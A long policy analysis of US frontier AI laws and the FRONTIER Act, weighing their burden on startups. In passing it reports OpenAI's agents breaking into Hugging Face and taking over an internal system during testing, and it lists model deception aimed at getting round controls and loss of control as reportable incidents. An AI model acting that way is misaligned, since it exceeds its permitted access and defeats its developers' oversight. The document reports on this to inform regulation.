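Most AI startups don't train large models and have no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer in New York. Guido Appenzeller's startup with $100 million for training would also be exempt, because it could not reach 10^26 operations.

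A young laboratory with billions from investors could cross the compute threshold while its revenue was still below $500 million. It would then have to publish a transparency report with seven items:

- its website;
- a way to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on using it.

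This is close to the fact sheet that Andreessen Horowitz itself wants Congress to require. The laboratory would also have to report critical safety incidents and could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

In all three laws, the main penalty section applies only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one above the revenue threshold. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue that never published a transparency report would be breaking the law in three states, but none of their attorneys general could fine it under that section. In California, an employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could still sue. Rules this light seem unlikely to stop anyone from founding a company.

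Startups that further train other developers' models are in a less certain position. All three laws count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, which will matter to a startup once it fine-tunes an open-weight model that has itself passed 10^26 operations. California and New York seem to exclude such a startup, because they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Illinois's shorter definition covers a person who "trains" a frontier model with the required computing power, and a lawyer could argue about whether the original developer's computing power counts.

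California could also extend its rules to smaller companies. Its legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Matt Perault's fear that lawmakers will widen the rules is therefore reasonable, at least for California. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

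### A patchwork or a common standard

Law firms disagree about how much the three laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a de facto national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as adding to an "emerging patchwork".

The texts of the laws support Davis Wright Tremaine's view of what a company has to write. The seven items are the same in all three states, as are the definitions of a critical safety incident and catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One transparency report can satisfy all three states, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline.

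The paperwork differs more. A large developer has to send its quarterly summaries of internal risks to an emergency office in California, another emergency agency in Illinois and a new office inside New York's financial regulator. New York and Illinois also require a statement of who owns the company, renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. These differences are nuisances for a company with $500 million in revenue. The Illinois audit is the only difference likely to cost much, and an exemption from it would help OpenAI and Google more than any startup.

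More states may pass their own laws, and the existing ones may diverge. New York's office, for example, can write regulations. But California and New York let their officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least about as strict. A developer could then file under the federal rule, though New York would still ask for a copy. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole law if the rule also required equivalent audits. Congress could therefore remove much of the duplication by passing a strong enough reporting duty, without preempting any state law.

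### State laws on the use of AI

Small companies have a much stronger complaint about state laws on particular uses of AI than about laws like the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* contrasts that act with bills on algorithmic discrimination, which place duties on any organisation that uses AI tools. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists other state efforts on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

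State AI rules can apply to a company that has never trained a model. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covers businesses that use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It exempts businesses with fewer than 50 employees from only some of its duties. A seven-person startup that sells hiring software in ten states might have to study ten sets of rules, and no $500 million revenue threshold would exempt it.

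Investors often cite the number of state bills as evidence of the burden. a16z counts more than 1,000 in 2025 and more than 1,500 by March 2026. But most bills never become law, and only three of the laws in force or on the way impose the full set of duties on frontier developers. The count includes bills that failed and rules that will never apply to a seven-person company, along with rules that could hurt one.

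### The moratorium of 2025

The House passed the broadest federal proposal in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with exceptions such as laws that treat AI like any other technology. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, then on 1 July voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

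The House version would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 until 2035 and contained no federal reporting duty, so officials would have had to rely on what developers chose to tell them.

The proposed ban on state AI laws fitted the startup argument better than any other federal proposal, because it would also have suspended state laws on how AI is used. Its breadth helped defeat it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, objected that states would lose the power to protect children and musicians before Congress had protected them. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

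### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order, after Congress had refused to do so. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes.

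Unlike the documents repealing Biden's order, the order openly used the startup argument, saying that a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for startups. It directed Commerce to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to report information. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The administration had repealed one federal reporting duty but was prepared to consider another if it would displace the states' duties.

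A president cannot preempt state law by order alone. He needs Congress, a court ruling, or an agency to which Congress has given the power, and it is doubtful that the FCC, which regulates communications networks, has that power over AI models. The order did not deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act "barely more than a week" later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

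### The White House legislative framework

In the December order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft recommendations for a federal law, which the White House published in March 2026. The White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI. It argued that states should not regulate model development at all, because development is an interstate matter that affects national security. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection.

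The framework opposed a new federal AI regulator and did not recommend a reporting duty. It suggested that national security agencies should understand the most capable models well enough to plan for the risks, partly by consulting their developers, who can decline. If Congress had followed these recommendations, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably have lost their force, and developers would have had no comparable federal duty.

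### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, House members Obernolte and Trahan (2026) offered opponents of the state laws a trade in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would preempt those laws but put similar duties into federal law. They published the bill as a discussion draft for comment and replaced it with the FRONTIER Act in July.

The draft used the same compute threshold as the states but added a second revenue line at $50 million. This changed the position of startups that train very large models:

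| Annual revenue of a developer above 10^26 | Under the three state laws | Under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | Transparency and incident reports, without fines | No reporting duties |
| $50 million to $500 million | Transparency and incident reports, without fines | Transparency and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million a day |
| More than $500 million | Framework, reports and fines; yearly audit in Illinois | Framework, reports, audits twice a year, and fines of up to $1 million a day |

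A laboratory with almost no revenue would have gained from the trade, even if it had a lot of capital. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue would have exchanged state duties that carry no fine for a federal duty that carries a very large one. Someone trying to protect growing startups would not have designed the middle row this way, and it may have been an oversight.

The draft would have given officials more information about accidents than the state laws do. Unlike those laws, it covered loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt, any theft of a frontier model's weights, and any failure of a model's safeguards. OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under that definition, but it would have had 15 days to do so, compared with three in New York and Illinois.

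In return, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, so it would not have blocked state laws on companion chatbots or general laws that happen to cover AI. It would probably have displaced the three frontier laws. State attorneys general could have chosen to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law. The reporting and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

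This trade would have changed little for most startups, because it would have removed frontier laws that hardly apply to them and kept the laws on AI use that do. The main exception is AB 2013, the California law on training data that xAI has challenged. It has no exemption for small companies, so a music startup that trains its own model would have welcomed its preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office confirming that the draft would have overridden AB 2013.

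Safety groups objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft protected too little to justify overriding the states. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper.

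Carson's description is only partly fair to the draft. The audits it required were stricter than those in Illinois, and California and New York require none. But he was right that states could not have responded to new risks from development while the ban lasted. At the pace Epoch AI found, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 23 in three years. States could not have lowered their thresholds in response and would have had to wait for Congress to act.

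### The dormant Commerce Clause

Opponents of state AI laws may not need Congress to act if the courts strike the laws down. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not interfere too much with such trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

According to a16z, the doctrine stops a state from favouring its own businesses, regulating conduct beyond its borders, or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. The firm concedes that AI laws rarely favour local companies. It worries more that one state's disclosure law will burden an open-source developer in another, whether or not the developer meant to offer anything in the state that passed the law.

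The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how companies elsewhere operate. New York could reply that it regulates models made available to New Yorkers, wherever the developer trains them. It would have a harder time defending its law against a developer whose only link to the state was that someone there had downloaded its weights.

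Challengers can still ask a court to compare costs and benefits under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had told a melon grower to pack its fruit inside the state, which meant building a packing plant for about $200,000. The Court said a burden must not be "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Nobody has a comparable cost figure for state AI laws, and a16z asks whether $3 of cost for each $1 of benefit would be enough to strike one down. In the pork case, several justices doubted that judges can make such comparisons at all.

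The startup argument would add little to a court challenge against the three frontier laws. The doctrine protects interstate trade, not small companies as such, and these laws cover very few startups. Most of the cost falls on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The benefit, early warning of a rare disaster, is hard to quantify, which also makes it hard to show that the cost is clearly excessive.

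Laws on the use of AI are easier to challenge in court, since they impose costs on many small businesses in other states. xAI relied partly on the dormant Commerce Clause when it sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. A successful suit would remove a state's rule without creating a federal one, so striking down SB 53 would leave the public and officials with less information.

### Three positions on preemption

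Supporters of preemption without a federal reporting duty, including the White House in its March framework, argue that companies build models in one place and sell them everywhere, so the largest states end up making policy for the whole country. This is a serious argument about who should govern, but it does not justify having no rule at all. Neither does the need to spare startups, since the frontier laws barely affect them.

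OpenAI, Anthropic, Obernolte and Trahan would accept preemption of state laws in exchange for a federal duty. Andreessen Horowitz would too, but its fact sheet would be a poor replacement for the states' incident reports. Whether such a trade is good depends on what the federal law requires and whether the duty and the preemption expire together.

A third camp wants Congress to set a minimum that states may exceed. This would leave states free to respond to new risks, but it only partly addresses the complaint about differing rules, since states could still add their own. Congress could reduce the problem by setting national compute and revenue thresholds and letting states add duties only for developers above them. Startups would then have the same exemption in every state, while states could still impose more duties on Google or OpenAI.

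*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026 where speakers argued for the last two positions. Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that the real question was whether the country would have a harmonised approach. He thought inconsistent rules would cost smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states. He cited the conflict between laws that make websites check users' ages and laws that limit the personal data they may keep to do so. This conflict illustrates a patchwork well, but it concerns online safety, and the three frontier laws do not contradict one another in this way.

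Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to keep handling children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Taken literally, this would give Congress control of the subject that the frontier laws cover and leave small companies with the varied state rules that Schruers complained about. But Fiefia does not want states to wait, and he plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew the bill earlier in 2026. He also criticised the three-year preemption in what Keith calls the Frontier AI Act, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

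Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve any direct clash between federal and state law. A federal law for frontier developers written this way would probably combine the 72-hour deadline of New York and Illinois with the Illinois audit, and a company that complied would have little more to do to meet any of the three states' laws. Schruers would get most of the harmonised standard he wanted, though it would be stricter than his members might like.

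Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but doubted that there would be much. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, the New York law and the first Illinois duties take effect on 1 January 2027.

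## Duties that rise with size: the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill is the main attempt in Congress to restore a federal reporting duty while sparing small companies the more expensive requirements. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to file a few reports. Richer developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and the richest would have to undergo continuing outside assessment.

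LawAI recounts that Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities helped persuade her. Two more members from each party joined them as original sponsors. One of the four, Scott Franklin, said the bill was aimed at a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That is true of nearly all startups, but one that trains a very large model would have duties whatever its revenue.

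### The three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer must meet two financial tests to move up to the tier for larger developers.

| Tier | Revenue in the past 36 months | AI spending in the past 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any |
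| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The thresholds are lower than they look because they cover three years. For a large developer, the revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, and the spending threshold about $333 million a year. Both count the company's affiliates, and the totals are recalculated on the first day of every month.

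Each tier owes its own duties and those of the tiers below it:

| Duty | Lowest tier that owes it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Frontier developer | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model | $1 million per violation per day |
| Incident report to the Commerce Department | Frontier developer | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
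| Report to law enforcement if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer | 24 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
| Published safety framework | Large | One year after enactment, or 90 days after becoming large if that is later | $1 million per violation per day |
| Independent audit | Large | Auditor hired by the same date, then every year | $1 million per violation per day |
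| Summary of risks from internal use | Large | Every three months, unless Commerce agrees to another schedule | $1 million per violation per day |
| Registration and fee | Large | Same date as the framework, then every year | $10,000 a day |
| Assessment by a licensed organisation | Very large | One year after Commerce licenses the first available assessor, or 90 days after becoming very large if that is later; reports at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

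A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive the reports, license the assessors and write the detailed rules.

The transparency report has eleven items. Seven are simple facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The other four concern risk assessments and related steps under a safety framework. A developer in the lowest tier isn't required to have a framework, so its report could be short.

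Registration looks more like a licence than the other duties do, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without it. But the under secretary has no stated power to refuse a filing. The company mainly has to name its offices, contacts and owners, including, if it is private, anyone who holds 5 percent or more of it. Some investors may dislike being named more than they dislike the fee.

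An auditor checks whether a company follows its safety framework, while an assessor judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough that its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk. The assessor cannot block a release but must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Which incidents a developer must report

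A developer would have to report four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

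The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Under the bill, unlike California's law, loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. However, the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could still be disputing whether the term applies well after the deadline.

OpenAI could have had such an argument in July over whether its agents' takeover of an internal software system counted as a loss of control. A lawyer could have said it didn't, because the agents were still inside a test and staff had taken the system offline. That defense would have been much weaker once OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

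The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the Australian government anything. A victim abroad would have depended on American officials to pass the notice on.

Developers could amend an incident report after filing it. The ban on knowingly false statements covers only transparency reports, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A small team could therefore report what it knew on the third day and correct it later, which makes a short deadline easier to meet.

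The June draft also counted any failure of a model's safeguards as an incident. H.R. 9925 omits this, so a developer that learned of a new jailbreak would not have to report it. This spares small developers much paperwork, since users find jailbreaks all the time. But officials could again first learn of a serious jailbreak from other companies, as they reportedly did before Commerce suspended Anthropic's models in June.

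### Thresholds that only go up

The under secretary would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but only Congress could lower them. In setting the thresholds, the under secretary would have to consider both cheaper chips, which are a reason to raise the compute threshold, and better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

States could not fill the gap either. The preemption clause would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reporting on developers of any AI model, including those below the federal threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be able to help make a biological weapon, its developer would owe no reports under the Act, Commerce could not change that, and no state could pass a reporting law to cover it.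 This is probably the bill's most valuable protection for startups just below the threshold, and it is the feature that supporters of reporting have most reason to dislike.

The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, which Utah legislator Doug Fiefia thought was too long. H.R. 9925 sets no end date, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

States would keep their general laws, rules for people who use or deploy AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchasing. A startup that sells hiring software would still have to follow differing state rules on hiring. A music startup would probably still have to comply with AB 2013, California's law on training data, because the clause covers training disclosures only when they relate to catastrophic risk. The June draft would have overridden AB 2013.

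California could argue that the word "new" does not cover SB 53's obligations, because that law has been in force since January 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. That would weaken California's argument, but judges do not have to follow a sponsor's summary.

### Four invented companies

The money in this table covers the past 36 months, and the last two companies have each trained a model above 10^26 operations.

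| Company | Tier | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| A startup that builds an application on another firm's model | None | Nothing |
| A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained above 10^26 | Unclear | Nothing, or transparency and incident reports |
| A laboratory with $3 billion in AI spending and no revenue | Frontier developer | Incident reports, and a transparency report if it releases a model |
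| A company with $8 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending | Very large | Every duty in the bill |

Saxena describes companies like the first as carrying the lightest requirements, but the Act's text gives them none. If Commerce suspended the model the application startup relies on, the startup's product would stop working, and the startup would have no right to its own hearing.

The second company is hard to classify. Its fine-tuned model is very likely a frontier model, because the bill counts the operations in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But the startup is a frontier developer only if it "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold.

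"The developer" in the sentence on fine-tuning could mean the startup or the original developer. On a narrow reading, only the startup's own computing counts. A startup that spent $1 million on fine-tuning at $2 per chip-hour would use about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than one percent of the threshold, and would have no duties. On a broad reading, fine-tuning is a form of training, so the startup has trained a frontier model, and the original developer's operations count towards the startup's total.

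The bill's definition of "substantial modification" adds to the confusion. The sentence refers to fine-tuning "or other substantial modification", which implies that all fine-tuning is a substantial modification. But elsewhere the bill defines the term as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, serious enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If only fine-tuning that met this definition counted, the law would not cover a startup that taught a model to draft contracts, though it might cover one that removed a model's safeguards. That would be a sensible place to draw the line. The under secretary would have to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, but those criteria would not settle whose computing counts in deciding whether a company is a frontier developer.

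The narrow reading seems better because it fits the grammar and Franklin's description of the bill. But a founder facing penalties of up to $1 million a day might file anyway.

There is also an argument for covering the second company. The bill extends to foreign developers that do business with Americans, but Commerce would find it hard to make a Chinese laboratory file reports. If the American startup that fine-tunes the laboratory's model is exempt, officials may get no report about a powerful model that many Americans use.

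The drafting has smaller faults, all easy to correct. The definitions are numbered, but other sections cite them by letter, so the compute threshold, which is the twelfth definition, appears as "subsection (l)". The copy from Trahan's office prints the threshold as "10✖26", which would mean 260 operations, though the office's summary gives 10^26. Read literally, an "affiliate" must be linked to the other company through an intermediary, which seems to exclude a directly owned subsidiary.

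### What a small developer would face

A startup that has raised $300 million, spent $140 million on one training run and sold nothing yet would have low ordinary costs under the bill. Even if the transparency report and a procedure for incidents cost $100,000 a year, that would be less than 0.1% of what it spent on the run.

California, New York and Illinois impose similar duties on a company this size, but their main penalty sections do not apply to it. Under H.R. 9925, the penalty for a transparency report that was 140 days late could be as large as the cost of the training run. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, would have to sue to collect the money, and a judge could award far less than the maximum. The maximum is the same for this startup as for the richest developer in the country, although $1 million is about a seventh of one day's sales for the company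 with $8 billion in revenue over three years.

The smallest developers also get the least time to prepare. Once a developer qualifies as large, it has at least 90 days to publish its framework. The transparency duty has no starting date or grace period, so it would apparently apply to any model a startup released after the president signed the bill. A developer that missed a report would have no right to correct the failure before facing a penalty.

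The confidentiality rules also favour the largest companies. The bill expressly exempts assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents, but it does not do the same for incident reports. Commerce would have to restrict access to incident reports, and a startup could probably rely on the general exemption for trade secrets. Still, the startup would be less certain that its report would stay confidential than a very large developer would be about its assessment.

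The June draft would have burdened this startup less because it exempted developers with up to $50 million in annual revenue. H.R. 9925 gives officials at least some information from every developer above the compute threshold, which is a gain. The reports seem unlikely to stop anyone from founding a laboratory, but the daily penalties are harder to defend.

### The laboratory with money and no revenue

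Because the bill requires revenue as well as AI spending, it does not cover a laboratory that has billions from investors and no customers. The third company would still not need a framework, audit or registration if it spent $30 billion instead of $3 billion.

If it kept its best model for its own research, it would not have to provide a transparency report either, since only a release triggers that duty. It also would not have to provide the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Officials would hear from it only after something had gone wrong. The Secretary could suspend its internal use of a dangerous model but would seldom know enough to do so.

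A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year can afford an auditor and a few compliance staff even if it has no sales, so lack of income is a weak defense of the revenue test. A model can also do harm before it has customers, as an unreleased prototype did when it broke into Hugging Face.

Once the laboratory's revenue over 36 months passed $50 million, it would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, who would start with hardly any compliance to check.

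### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers all three tiers.

A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The order would lapse a week after the decision unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and be renewable. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A startup that spends $100 million a year would spend about $12 million in those 45 days, possibly with its only product offline. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require Commerce to persuade a judge first.

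In return, the act would protect developers by barring federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the June action against Anthropic, though Commerce could still say that an export order had another purpose, such as keeping a model away from foreign users.

An order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the suspended model, but it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. If the second invented company had downloaded the weights and worked alone, the order would cover its model but might not bind the company. This ambiguity matters because disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

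### Possible changes to the bill

Congress could give new frontier developers the same 90 days that large ones get, and let them correct a late transparency report within, say, 30 days before any penalty. It should not extend this grace period to incident reports, because a notice that arrives a month late is of little use. It could also tie the maximum fine to the cost of the company's computing, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did.

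A different financial test would cover the third company. If spending $1 billion over 36 months were enough by itself, the laboratory would need a framework and an audit, while a startup that spends $100 million a year would stay in the lowest tier. Changing "and" to "or" instead would be worse, because a startup above 10^26 operations with $17 million in yearly sales would then need an auditor. Spending is harder to check than sales, since a private company decides which salaries count as AI development, but the amounts are large enough that few companies would be close to the threshold.

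European Commission guidelines from 2025 offer a precedent for fine-tuning. Under them, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost about $47 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The bill moves partway towards a single filing by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports. This works only while states have no reporting rules of their own, and Trahan's later changes would put that in doubt.

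### Rival bills

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July. It would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. Voluntary reporting places no burden on startups, but it would have let OpenAI decide whether to report the Australian breach.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests for coverage. The computing to train the system must cost more than $100 million, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies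 would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

Those tests spare startups more thoroughly than the FRONTIER Act does. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face intrusion that prompted it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that such a law could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what it requires. That objection could apply to any minimum standard, and the summer's break-ins do not suggest that competition alone was keeping standards high.

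Other lawmakers would regulate much more, or differently. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims sue when AI agents hack them, and a separate bill from Trahan would do the same. Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework under which developers would promptly report failures of critical safeguards, the category that H.R. 9925 dropped. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) surveys these proposals. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have also held talks on AI legislation.

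### After the midterms

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. The hearing apparently did not take place. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's referral to two House committees, and accounts of Congress in November mention no hearing. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

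Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the bill. Lieu will join the party's House leadership, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, will enter the House.

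Trahan is already rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of a version with *floor preemption*, which would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the Act and override weaker ones. Ten days later she had not released the text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

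H.R. 9925 as introduced would spare developers below 10^26 operations from state reporting laws on catastrophic risk. If the bill instead set only a floor, startups could lose that protection, because a state could presumably set its own threshold at 10^25 and call its law more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Uniform national thresholds would avoid much of this problem.

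Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before January. He has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data* that House Democrats are also considering a select committee on AI, though some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against it to keep their own authority over the subject.

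A reporting bill could pass the House in 2027 with Democratic votes alone. In the Senate it would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. If he vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 31 votes beyond the Democrats' 259 in the House and 11 beyond their 56 in the Senate.

Republicans whose votes Trahan needs will probably ask to restore the original preemption clause. OpenAI and Anthropic would welcome that, but safety groups and many Democrats would resist it. A federal reporting law in 2027 therefore looks less likely than not, unless another serious incident makes delay harder to defend.
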